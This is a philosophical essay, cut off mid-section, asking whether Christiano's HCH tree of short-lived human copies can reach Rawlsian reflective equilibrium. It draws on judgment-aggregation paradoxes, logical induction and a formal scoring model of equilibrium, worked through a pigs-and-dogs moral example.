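# Whether a tree of short-lived copies can reach reflective equilibrium

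## The tree of copies and the method of reflective equilibrium

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is a thought experiment about what a person would conclude after thinking a question through properly. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), proposed it in 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves. Each copy works briefly on one smaller question, can ask further copies still smaller questions, returns an answer and remembers nothing afterwards. The copies form a tree with the original question at the top.

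The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed reflective equilibrium as an account of how people come to hold justified beliefs. In ethics, people reach it by adjusting their judgments about particular cases, their general principles and their background beliefs until all of these fit together. Philosophers usually picture one thinker doing this over a long time, considering many beliefs at once. Each copy in Christiano's tree has only a short time, and most see only a small part of the work. So it is an open question whether the tree can reach reflective equilibrium or whether it defines some other kind of judgment.

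### Hugh and his machine

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a republication of a 2016 text, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, which brings in another imitated Hugh, and so on. The name is also recursive, since the last H in HCH stands for HCH.

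Christiano meant this machine, which nobody can build, as an ideal that a real system could approximate. One example is an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. He hoped that such a system could be as capable as the algorithm inside it and still reflect the person's judgment, but he admitted that he did not know whether to expect either.

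In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked where the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the perfectly imitated Hugh does the same, and no one ever does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails and described one that works: Hugh answers whatever he can answer directly and splits only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, the first Hugh might not see a proof, but he might see that three lemmas (smaller results) would give him one. He asks for each lemma separately. The copy that gets the first lemma may split it again, and somewhere further down a copy gets a piece it can prove and sends the proof up. Vaniver also noted that the same lemma might be useful in many places, in which case copies all over the tree would waste work by proving it thousands of times.

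The definition leaves several settings open. Rafael Harth, also in the comments, treated HCH as a family of schemes that vary in who the person is and how much time each copy gets, not counting time spent waiting for replies. The maximum message size and the number of levels in the tree also have to be chosen. In an earlier essay, *Implementing Our Considered Judgment*, Christiano gave himself a few days per question and let questions and answers be computer files of up to one gigabyte. The research organisation Ought considered much shorter times in *Factored Cognition*, its project on solving hard problems with small contributions from people who do not know the big picture. The project's starting point is fifteen minutes at a computer, which is enough to look up facts and weigh some considerations, but probably too little to learn an unfamiliar field of physics.

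Depth can make up for some of this, though it is unclear how much. A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each copy has one day and can pass on ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies, which together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly what it takes to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies may also pass on pointers (references to material they have not read themselves). He added that it depends on the person and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it remained doubtful because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

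The method can fail if the wrong person is copied or if each copy has too little time. Christiano conceded in *Implementing Our Considered Judgment* that a four-year-old with this kind of help would probably have no better views on political economy than the child's first reaction. He thought his own answers would be no good either if each copy of him had only a few seconds. He hoped that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because an adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer.

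Every copy starts from the same mental state, with everything Hugh knew and cared about at the outset. It can learn during its own hour or day, but what it learns survives only if the copy writes it down in a message. A copy that gets a question about euthanasia does not remember answering one about abortion last week, because another copy answered it. It cannot grow used to a subject over months or return to a problem after a bad night. It can notice that two of Hugh's answers conflict only if somebody has shown it both.

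### A problem that splits well

This hardly matters for some problems. In a 2021 forum discussion, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the example of deciding where to buy a house. Cotra was open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood had dozens of features that mattered, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. Given plenty of time, Cotra would go through them all in turn, but a large number of clones could divide the work. Each clone could inspect one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would use these reports to judge each neighbourhood as a whole, others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the copy at the top would choose.

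If there are two hundred cities with thirty neighbourhoods each, and thirty features to inspect per neighbourhood, the clones make 180,000 inspections and 6,000 overall judgments. The knockout then takes 5,999 comparisons in thirteen rounds, and no clone reads more than thirty short reports.

The division works because the inspections do not depend on one another. What one clone learns about rents does not change the crime rate on another clone's street. The clones also share the same tastes, so nobody has to explain how much walkability is worth. But people who look at many houses sometimes discover about halfway through that they mind noise more than they thought, and then they reconsider the houses they liked on the first day. In the tree, the clones who approved those houses have finished, so someone higher up would have to see the need and send out new clones with a note about noise.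 This is a small fix when choosing a house, but a large part of ethics is discovering what one minds and then revisiting earlier judgments.

### Goodman's circle and Rawls's method

Goodman described this kind of revision in logic before it had a name. In the lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, part of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked what justifies an inference. A good inference follows the rules, but the rules need justification too. Goodman thought they got it from fitting the inferences people accept, whereas some philosophers look for a self-evident axiom. If a rule yields an inference that people are unwilling to accept, they amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule that they are unwilling to amend, they reject the inference. He admitted that this looks flagrantly circular but called the circle virtuous, because "in the agreement achieved lies the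 only justification needed for either". He compared the process to defining a word. A definition of "fish" has to match most of what people call fish, but people accept one that leaves out whales.

Rawls brought the procedure into political philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. The thinker begins with considered judgments, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, are those that people make when they are reasonably well informed, neither scared nor upset, and stand to gain or lose nothing by the answer. Rawls also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. A considered judgment can concern a single case or be as general as a first principle. Principles are distinguished by how people use them. A person treats a principle as a candidate summary of their moral outlook and checks whether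 it fits their judgments. When the two conflict, the person may revise either one. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points".

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example from medical care. Many people start out thinking that rationing treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race, since both traits are morally irrelevant. Then they consider more cases and notice that everybody ages while nobody changes race. A rule that treats the old differently from the young, if it holds over whole lifespans, does not leave some people worse off than others in the way a racial rule does. So they may come to accept rationing by age under some conditions while still rejecting rationing by race under all conditions. Their judgment about age has changed, and so has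 their idea of what makes a trait morally irrelevant. They could hardly have learned this by asking one copy to inspect "age" and another to inspect "race" and then adding up the reports, because they learned it by comparing the two.

Reflective equilibrium requires that a person's beliefs be consistent, that some of them support or explain others, and that the person have no remaining inclination to revise them. Rawls distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium by how much the person has to take into account. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, found this distinction only implicit in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* and explicit in a later article, *The Independence of Moral Theory*. In the narrow kind, people look for principles that match the judgments they already hold and smooth out a few irregularities. A utilitarian and a Kantian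 can both do that and keep roughly the same views. In the wide kind, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, awkward thought experiments, and any relevant findings from psychology or economics, and they may end up changing nearly all their views.

Mikhail also complained that commentators keep reading their own meanings into Rawls's term. Rawls's own account was partly psychological, but the philosopher Norman Daniels, whose account of wide equilibrium many people treat as authoritative, deliberately left psychology out. This difference bears on the tree of copies. If equilibrium is a condition of a particular person's sense of justice, it matters a good deal whose mind, or how many minds, put the set of propositions together, but it should not matter much if all that counts is how coherent the set is.

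Rawls's wide equilibrium requires a thinker to consider every principle to which their judgments might plausibly conform, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and he doubted that anyone could ever reach it. A tree has an advantage here over a single life. In *Implementing Our Considered Judgment*, Christiano imagined himself thinking through each consideration in unlimited detail and going through all possible theories, which is close to the breadth Rawls wanted. I expect adjusting the views to one another to be harder than covering them all. Somebody has to notice that a principle, a judgment about a case and a claim from psychology conflict, and then decide which to revise, given how each change would affect the rest.

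### Whether the tree stands in for a long think

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it has plenty of problems. In the earlier essay he had borrowed a term from philosophy, calling answers a reflective equilibrium when a further round of reflection leaves them unchanged, a condition he wrote as J = R[J]. Kennaway objected in the comments that Hugh gains only speed from the machine, since it gives him the answer he would have reached unaided. This objection assumes that many short-lived Hughs would reach the same answer as one patient Hugh, which is the claim that most needs an argument.

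The 2021 discussion of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do turned to this point. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested letting the supervisor think for a long time. A business owner who cannot write a good contract today might manage it after a year of studying the relevant law. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, replied that HCH adds people but gives no one more time, and asked where the idea of an equivalence had come from. Cotra answered with the example of the house. Wentworth took this to assume that problems factor, meaning they break into parts that people can solve separately, and Cotra agreed, at least for judging whether an AI's proposed action is a good one.

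Another participant, Raemon, understood the hope to be that the short thinkers would divide the work well enough to match one human thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed that he had this in mind, if all goes well, and said that nobody knows whether it will. He added that it is unclear what ten thousand years of thought by one human would mean, and that HCH is a way to give the phrase some meaning.

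Shah then retreated to a weaker claim. He said the comparison with a person thinking for a long time was mostly an aid to intuition, and safety required only that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found this more sensible and denied that the tree was structurally equivalent to a person thinking for a long time, and Shah agreed. Cotra, too, claimed only that the tree might deliver the benefits of long thought, and knew that no one in it thinks for long.

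That settlement is good enough for contracts, because a contract that holds up in court is a good one, however a billion copies divided the work of drafting it. The standard for moral justification is stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that when critics object that we have no special reason to believe considered judgments, defenders of reflective equilibrium point to the process by which a person examines and revises them. If that process is what justifies the result, the lack of structural equivalence could matter even where the results agree.

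There are two ways to ask whether the tree can reach reflective equilibrium. One is to ask whether it can arrive at the same verdicts as the person would. Rawls allowed that one person might have several equilibria, depending on the starting judgments and the course of the reflection, so it would be enough for the tree to reach one of them.

The other question is whether the person would be as justified in holding those verdicts. People can pursue reflective equilibrium together as well as alone, which counts in the tree's favour. But a principle has no influence on the equilibrium until the deliberator is persuaded of it, and the copy at the top may never see the considerations that persuaded the copies below.

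The top copy can also misjudge how much support a principle has. Suppose Hugh is convinced that no one should be very badly off. One copy cites this conviction in favour of a principle of justice that guarantees everyone a minimum. Another copy, asked about free will, relies on the same conviction to conclude that no one is responsible for their choices, and a third derives the guaranteed minimum from that conclusion. Daniels would not count the second argument as independent support, since it rests on the judgment that already supported the principle. A top copy that reads only the conclusions will count the conviction twice, though its verdict may still be the one Hugh would have reached by considering everything together.

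## Stable answers and coherent beliefs

Christiano's equation J = R[J] precisely defines what it means for someone to have finished reflecting. But people can finish reflecting and still hold beliefs that contradict one another, if the questions they ask never reveal the contradiction.

### What the equation requires

J is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. R[Q, J] is the answer Christiano would write to question Q after a few days with unlimited access to J, and R[J] is the function that returns this answer for every Q. Christiano thought of R[J] as an improved J, since a person who can consult J on anything ought to do at least as well as J alone. When R[J] gives the same answers as J, so that J = R[J], he has reached what he calls a reflective equilibrium.

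Such a J can give much better answers than the person who defines it. To decide whether White wins from some chess position, Christiano would go through White's moves and ask J about each resulting position. He can recognize checkmate without asking J. So a J that satisfies the equation is right about checkmates, therefore about positions one move earlier, and so on back to the opening, even though Christiano is not a perfect player.

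If J must give definite answers, the equation may have no solution. Suppose Hugh answers one particular question by putting the same question to J and writing down the opposite. If J returns "yes", R[J] returns "no", and vice versa, so no J with a definite answer satisfies the equation. A J that returns "yes" or "no" with equal probability does, because reversing its answers leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano therefore let J be random and relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex region (one without holes or dents) into itself maps at least one point to itself.

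The theorem applies because file size and time are limited. With files of at most a gigabyte, there are finitely many questions and answers, though the number has more than two billion digits. A randomized J gives each possible answer to each question some probability. These probabilities are the coordinates of a point, and the points form a convex region because a mixture of two randomized Js is another randomized J. R maps this region into itself, and it does so continuously because Hugh can make only so many calls in a few days. The chance that he writes a given answer is a sum of products of the chances of the replies he might get, so a slight change in J changes R[J] only slightly. Therefore, R[J] = J for some J.

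*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves a related result without a limit on size. Its oracle answers whether a computer program will output 1 with more than a given probability, and the programs may themselves call the oracle. Since there are infinitely many programs, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of a different theorem, Kakutani's. Each step of the proof, as restated in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), either forces a particular value or leaves the value free. Self-consistency determines some answers and leaves others open, as it does for Hugh's moral beliefs.

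A finite tree is not a fixed point, because the copies at the bottom have nobody to ask and give Hugh's unaided answers, J₀. The copies one level up return R[J₀], the copies above them R[R[J₀]], and so on. The tree agrees with the fixed point on any question where every chain of sub-questions reaches something Hugh can answer unaided before the tree runs out of levels. Chess questions meet this condition if the tree has enough levels. But on the question that Hugh answers contrarily, successive levels alternate between yes and no, so the top copy's answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. Christiano accepted that HCH has a class of solutions where questions loop, and that excluding a bad one takes work.

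Moral questions easily lead back to themselves because cases and principles depend on each other, as in Goodman's circle. Vaniver suggested that each copy could pass down a record of the questions above it, so that a later copy would notice if its question repeated an earlier one. That copy would know to stop asking, but it would still have to decide what to think.

### Pigs and dogs

Suppose Hugh's unaided answers to three questions are these:

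- (a) Is it permissible to eat pigs? Yes.
- (b) Is it permissible to eat dogs? No.
- (c) Are pigs and dogs alike in every morally relevant respect? Yes.

Hugh has to give up at least one answer, but any two are compatible. He can approve of eating pigs and condemn eating dogs if the animals differ in some way that matters. He can approve of eating pigs and think the two animals are alike if eating dogs is also fine. And he can condemn eating dogs and think the two are alike if eating pigs is also wrong.

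Suppose each copy checks its answer against J's answer to one of the other two questions, and revises only if the two conflict. No copy finds a conflict, so R[J] = J and the jointly contradictory answers are a fixed point. A billion copies checking this way, at any number of levels, would return the same three answers.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) calls a set of statements minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any one member makes it consistent. Hugh's three answers form such a set, so checking them in pairs cannot reveal the inconsistency.

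Real people make a similar mistake. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2002) argues, partly from an experiment about punitive damages, that people who judge moral or legal cases in isolation produce a pattern they would reject if they could see it whole. The paper attributes this largely to people comparing a case they see alone with other cases involving the same kind of harm. Asked about each alone, Hugh would probably compare pigs with cows and chickens, and dogs with cats. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* that Mark Kelman questioned how much coherence matters. His doubt may be fair about the law, but it doesn't apply to reflective equilibrium, which requires coherence by definition.

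A better rule is to let each copy see J's answers to both of the other questions. It keeps Hugh's unaided answer if that is compatible with what it sees, and otherwise reverses it. The contradictory answers are no longer stable, since every copy now sees the conflict. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no, exactly three are stable, and all three are coherent:

| What Hugh gives up | Pigs permissible? | Dogs permissible? | Alike? |
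|---|---|---|---|
| Eating pigs | No | No | Yes |
| His objection to eating dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The likeness | Yes | No | No |

Nothing in J = R[J] favours one row over another. A finite tree that follows this rule still picks one, but for a poor reason. The bottom copies answer yes, no, yes. The copies one level up all see a conflict and reverse these answers, which gives no, yes, no. On the next level, the copy with the pig question finds that Hugh's original approval is compatible with the new answers and returns to it, and the copy with the dog question likewise returns to "no". The copy with the likeness question sees different verdicts on pigs and dogs and concludes that the animals must differ. The result is yes, no, no, and every higher level repeats it. A deep tree therefore outputs that pigs and dogs differ in a morally relevant way, although no copy has found such a difference,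 only because denying (c) is compatible with any answers to the other two questions.

If J draws each reply independently, there is also a randomized solution in which J approves of eating pigs 71% of the time, condemns eating dogs 71% of the time, and calls the animals alike 41% of the time. Its answers to the three questions contradict one another about 24% of the time. This solution is a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that one exists.

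Which answer Hugh should give up depends on his other beliefs. If he gives up pork, he probably has to give up beef too and think worse of farmers he admires. If he accepts eating dogs, he has to explain away a conviction that may be among his firmest. If he denies that the animals are alike, he has to find a relevant difference between them. He might say that people keep dogs as companions, but that would make it fine to eat a stray dog and wrong to eat a neighbour's pet pig, and he may not believe either. He may also have relied on the similarity in other judgments, such as that tormenting a pig is as bad as tormenting a dog.

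Every copy remembers these beliefs, since it has Hugh's memory, but the rule gives it no reason to consult them. Choosing well takes holistic revision, which means changing a belief based on its effect on the whole set. One formal model of reflective equilibrium uses an achievement function to score how good a whole set is, but the rule the copies follow has no such function.

### Judges who disagree and copies who start out the same

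A group of people can also hold contradictory views when none of its members does. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. One judge accepts both points and finds the defendant liable. Another accepts the contract but not the breach, and the third accepts the breach but not the contract, so both vote against liability. There are now majorities for the contract, for the breach, and against liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another example, three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but all three workers reject the proposal.

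List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts any combination of rational individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

This does not apply directly to the tree. If three copies of Hugh each judged all three questions at the start and then voted, they would be unanimous, and the outcome would be exactly as consistent as Hugh is. The theorem also assumes that every individual is consistent, which Hugh is not. The court's contradiction comes from voting, but in the pigs-and-dogs example Hugh already had the contradiction and the tree only fails to remove it.

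But the copies are identical only until they start work. A copy that spends a day on pigs will read different things and think of different examples from one that spends the day comparing animal minds. Even the wording of a question may matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject made them less susceptible. By the evening, copies of Hugh may hold different views, each internally consistent.

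*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes almost this situation. Half the members of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above it would cause global warming. The committee lets each half decide the question it knows about. The emissions experts think that emissions are above the threshold but that this would not cause warming. The climate experts think that emissions above the threshold would cause warming, but that emissions are below it. So the committee accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that this causes warming, while every member denies that there will be warming.

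The same can happen to Hugh. Suppose the copy with the pig question decides that eating pigs is fine and eating dogs is not, so the animals must differ somehow. The copy with the likeness question reads about pain and intelligence and decides that the animals are alike, so nobody should eat either. Both views are coherent. But if the top copy accepts the first copy's verdict on pigs, the second copy's verdict on likeness, and their shared verdict that eating dogs is wrong, it returns to the contradiction Hugh started with, this time because of the division of labour.

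Dietrich and List proved that the same problem arises for all sets of what they call connected propositions. Two propositions are conditionally dependent if a version of each (itself or its negation) is compatible with some set of other propositions, but the two versions together are not. For example, if Hugh accepts that eating dogs is wrong, he can accept that eating pigs is fine or that pigs and dogs are alike, but not both. If all the propositions are linked in this way, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, let two people each decide a proposition, respect unanimous judgments, and always return a consistent result.

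One way to avoid the conflict is to give people only questions that are not entangled. Cotra's house inspections met this condition, but most ethical questions don't. Another way is to have members defer to each other. Dietrich and List showed that the conflict disappears if even one member adopts the others' judgments on the matters that are theirs to decide. This is easy in HCH, since any copy can ask J and accept the reply. But if the copy with the dog question defers about pigs and about likeness, it has to approve of eating dogs. The tree is then consistent again, but its verdict depends on which copies deferred to which.

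A committee faces the same arbitrariness when it derives some judgments from others. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List 2005) gives an example in which experts vote on whether air pollution exceeds a limit, whether pollution above the limit causes respiratory disease, and whether residents are at greater risk. The majority judgments conflict, so the experts can treat any two of the propositions as premises and derive the third. The three choices of premises give three different consistent sets of judgments, just as Hugh has three. List and Pettit found no independent way to tell which propositions should be premises. List points out that whoever controls the order in which a group considers its questions can therefore influence the answers. In HCH, the copy at the top mostly controls that order, and it may not know that it is influencing the answers.

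Copies' errors are also less independent than those of committee members. In List's model, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Fifty copies of Hugh who get the same question in the same words will mostly make the same error. List calculates that if fifty people who are right 60% of the time split into two groups, with one premise each, specialising has to raise their reliability to about 64% to make up for the lost votes. Hugh loses almost nothing by giving his copies different questions, because duplicates answering the same question add little.

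### What a prudent Hugh would have to ask

The obvious reply is that Hugh would be more careful. Christiano hoped for good results only when the human is "suitably prudent and wise", and such a person would not stop after comparing an answer about pigs with one other answer. He would ask J, "What else bears on this?" Christiano intended J to be used partly for finding overlooked considerations.

This questioning keeps contradictions out of any J that has definite answers and satisfies J = R[J], provided that two conditions hold. First, for every minimally inconsistent set of answers that J might return, at least one copy working on a question in the set must also ask J all the other questions in it. Second, when that copy sees the conflict, it must return a different answer from the one J gives. If J contained a contradiction, the copy would therefore change its answer, and R[J] would differ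 from J. These conditions do not guarantee that such a J exists, though, and a randomized J can still contradict itself, as it did about pigs and dogs.

The sets of commitments that clash can be large. Suppose Hugh holds that an act is wrong only if it has at least one of ten features, that a certain act is wrong, and, feature by feature, that the act has none of them. These twelve statements are inconsistent together, but any eleven of them are consistent. If Hugh has a hundred commitments and does not know in advance which of them clash, there are 4,950 pairs to check, 161,700 triples and about 1.2 billion sets of six. The tree that cousin_it described, with its 1.1 billion copies, could not give every set of six to a separate copy. In practice the search would be more selective. One copy could go through the ten features and report that the act has none of them, which leaves three statements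 for the copy above to compare, but somebody would first have to realise that these features are worth going through.

The weakness of asking what else bears on a question is that the answer also comes from J. If Hugh does not think of dogs when he hears about pigs, a copy that lists everything relevant to eating pigs will leave dogs out. Another copy that checks the list may well judge it complete. The omission is then as stable as any of Hugh's beliefs, and further rounds of the same questions will not uncover it. Hugh's prudence helps only if it includes ways of searching that do not depend on what first comes to his mind, such as working through every commitment he has recorded about animals.

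J may be free of contradictions and still not be what Hugh would endorse on reflection. Suppose J includes the judgments that eating pigs is acceptable, that eating dogs is acceptable, and that the two animals are alike, but Hugh would rather condemn eating either if he compared whole positions. Reaching that position requires changing two answers at once. The copy answering the pig question sees the other two judgments in J, so it would create a contradiction if it alone switched. The copy answering the dog question is in the same position. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing alone, even if everyone would do better by changing together.

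Hugh can avoid this problem by first asking J, "Which overall view about eating animals should I hold?" and taking his verdict on pigs from the reply. If the copies with the dog and likeness questions did the same, all three answers would change together. For J = R[J] to amount to reflective equilibrium in Rawls's wide sense, the copy that answers this larger question has to compare whole sets of commitments, along with the rival principles and the arguments that might persuade Hugh to revise them. It can delegate the details, but it must learn enough from the replies to recognise a better set if there is one. Otherwise its choice may be stable only because it rests on what the philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

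### Learning over many days

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has compared HCH with logical induction, a model in which beliefs do change over time. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which the probabilities are prices and the traders are simple strategies for betting on the statements. Traders that do well gain influence over later prices. The market counts as rational if no feasible trading strategy can make money from it without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

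In the version Demski considers, traders can consult the market while deciding how to trade, much as Hugh can consult J. Each day's prices are therefore a fixed point of the kind HCH describes, even on the first day, when the market is an arbitrary collection of traders and its prices are unreliable. Good judgment develops later, if at all. Demski calls HCH a "freeze-frame" of this process because the whole tree, however large, corresponds to a single moment of thought. Letting HCH consult HCH only gives HCH again, so the definition contains no further step by which it could improve.

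The market corrects contradictions by letting traders profit from them. Suppose contracts that pay a dollar if a statement is true cost 90 cents for "eating pigs is permissible", 10 cents for "eating dogs is permissible" and 90 cents for "pigs and dogs are alike". A trader can sell the contracts on pigs and likeness, buy the one on dogs, and collect $1.70 overall. The trader will then owe at most a dollar, because if both of the statements sold are true, the contract on dogs pays out too. This guarantees a profit of at least 70 cents. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If such prices persisted, a trader who noticed them would grow richer, and the trades would move the prices until the opportunity was gone.

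Even so, any of the three contract prices could be the one that changes, and the market provides no more reason than the tree does to change one rather than another. It does have a record of which traders have been right before. Proofs eventually settle many of the bets in mathematics, but nothing settles a bet on whether eating pigs is permissible, so the comparison is least helpful for the questions to which philosophers usually apply reflective equilibrium.

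A commenter on Demski's post contrasted deliberation, which HCH is about, with trial and error, which the commenter thought logical induction is about. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimizes its own criterion, which may not be what the person wants. Deliberation can stay closer to the person's preferences, but "who knows if it works". Demski thought the distinction was less sharp, because deliberation also involves revising one's beliefs over time, and HCH lacks a standard for doing that well. Logical inductors provably trust their later opinions more than their current ones. No one has proved anything comparable about Hugh and his tree. Demski wondered whether one could do so by assuming that people who deliberate eventually notice and repair any Dutch book that a computer could find efficiently. This assumption is close to the condition on Hugh's questions, but it is stated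 in terms of bets and adds the word "eventually".

HCH could imitate the market to some extent. Demski notes that Hugh, the human in the tree, can carry out such a computation by hand, with each copy passing the current state on in its question, so a tree could in principle contain many successive days of trading. But Hugh would have to think of this at the start and know how to set it up, since no copy remembers how earlier attempts went. Demski saw this as the reason to want something beyond HCH, because being the human in the tree is hard and a person can get better at it with practice. He did not know how to build that practice into the definition for an actual human, other than by simulating the person thinking for longer.

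## How small-step revision performs in a formal model of reflective equilibrium

Hugh has to compare whole sets of beliefs to choose well between the three coherent positions on pigs and dogs, and philosophers have rarely spelled out how to do that. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model that a computer can run. It scores every combination of beliefs and principles, so we can check how often a series of small revisions misses the best result.

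### A score for whole sets of beliefs

The model represents a topic as a pool of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates it with four sentences about killing one person to save five. Three are verdicts on cases: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters; a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five; and a bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five. The fourth is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies the verdicts on the judge and the fat man but contradicts the verdict on diverting the trolley.

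A person's commitments, C, are the sentences they accept. They can be undecided about some sentences, and their commitments can conflict, as long as they never accept a sentence together with its own negation. Their theory, T, consists of sentences from the same pool that they use as principles, and it has to be consistent. The achievement function, Z, scores commitments and theory together on three measures:

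- Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. The person gets one penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 points for each consequence of the theory that they have not accepted.
- Systematicity is how much follows from how few principles. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory (including the principles themselves).
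- Faithfulness is how close the person has stayed to their initial commitments. They get one penalty point for each initial commitment they have dropped or now deny. New commitments cost nothing.

For account and faithfulness, the model divides the penalty points by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Each measure is then 1 − x², where x is the resulting fraction, so small faults barely lower it but large ones lower it a lot. Z is a weighted average of account, systematicity and faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues weighted at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their main examples.

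The person begins with their initial commitments and any theory. They choose the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with the new theory, and keep alternating, breaking ties at random. They stop when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually, because no step lowers Z and there are only finitely many states.

In Freivogel's example, someone who starts with the three verdicts adopts the principle as their theory and then changes their mind about diverting the trolley. With Freivogel's weights (0.55, 0.35 and 0.10), Z rises from 0.942 to its maximum of 0.994. The change of mind may seem too quick, since many people are surer that one may divert the trolley than they are of any principle, but in the model all commitments count equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version would give some commitments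 more weight.

The process stops at a fixed point, a state that stays the same when both steps are repeated. A global optimum is a state with the highest possible Z. The two can differ because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and reaching a global optimum may require changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum a full RE (reflective equilibrium) state if its theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

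### Pigs and dogs again

Hugh's three answers make a pool small enough to score by hand. He thinks that eating pigs is permissible, that eating dogs is not, and that the two animals are alike. Any two of these answers make a good theory. If he chooses the first and the third, they imply that eating dogs is permissible, which contradicts one of his three commitments. Account is therefore 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889. Systematicity is also 0.889, because the theory has two principles and three consequences, and faithfulness is still 1. With Beisbart and colleagues' weights, Z is 0.35 × 0.889 + 0.55 × 0.889 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.900.

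Hugh then adjusts his commitments to the theory and accepts eating dogs. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.889, and Z rises to 0.928. He stops there because he cannot improve Z by changing only his theory or only his commitments. The other two pairs of answers would have led him to the other two coherent positions, where Z is also 0.928. The model picks one of the three at random, so Hugh has no better reason for his choice than the tree had.

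None of the three is a global optimum. Hugh could score 0.956 by keeping only one of his original beliefs, making it his entire theory, and having no opinion on the other two questions. He cannot get there step by step because Z falls whichever change he makes first, to 0.833 if he reduces his theory to one principle and to 0.880 if he drops the two commitments. The copies faced the same problem when they had to change two answers together to reach the position Hugh preferred.

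Most people would not consider this optimum an improvement, since somebody who asks whether they may eat dogs wants to reach a view about it. It scores highest because a theory with a single principle always gets the full score for systematicity, however little follows from it. With weights of 0.4 for account and 0.3 each for systematicity and faithfulness, the three coherent positions are the optima, each with a score of 0.933, and the process reaches one of them. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should come from the method itself, the topic or the person.

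The tie between the three positions disappears when Hugh's other beliefs are included. Suppose he also believes that tormenting a pig is as bad as tormenting a dog, and that this follows from the likeness between the two animals. With the original weights, he scores 0.959 if he keeps the likeness and changes his mind about eating either animal. If he keeps both of his verdicts on eating and denies the likeness, he scores at most 0.914, because he has lost the principle that accounted for his belief about torment. The process never chooses this position, but the tree's rule would still choose it, because its copies look only at the first three answers.

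Beisbart and colleagues tested the process on a pool of seven sentences connected by eight simple implications. Starting from 500 random sets of initial commitments, it ended at a global optimum 95% of the time, and three quarters of these optima were full reflective equilibrium states. When they instead varied the weights, using four fixed sets of initial commitments, 88% of the fixed points were global optima. These are good results, but at each step the simulated person could switch to any theory or set of commitments, however different from the current one.

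### Changing one sentence at a time

Real people cannot consider every possible set of commitments at each step. A person can accept, reject or be undecided about each of nine sentences, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sets. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) therefore compared the original process with one in which the person may change their attitude to at most one sentence per step. With nine sentences, that leaves 19 options, including changing nothing.

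Freivogel and Cacean compare the possible states to the squares of a chessboard. Someone who can see the whole board goes directly to the best square. The original, semi-global process searches an entire row or column at a time, holding the theory or the commitments fixed. The local process searches only the nearest squares in that row or column.

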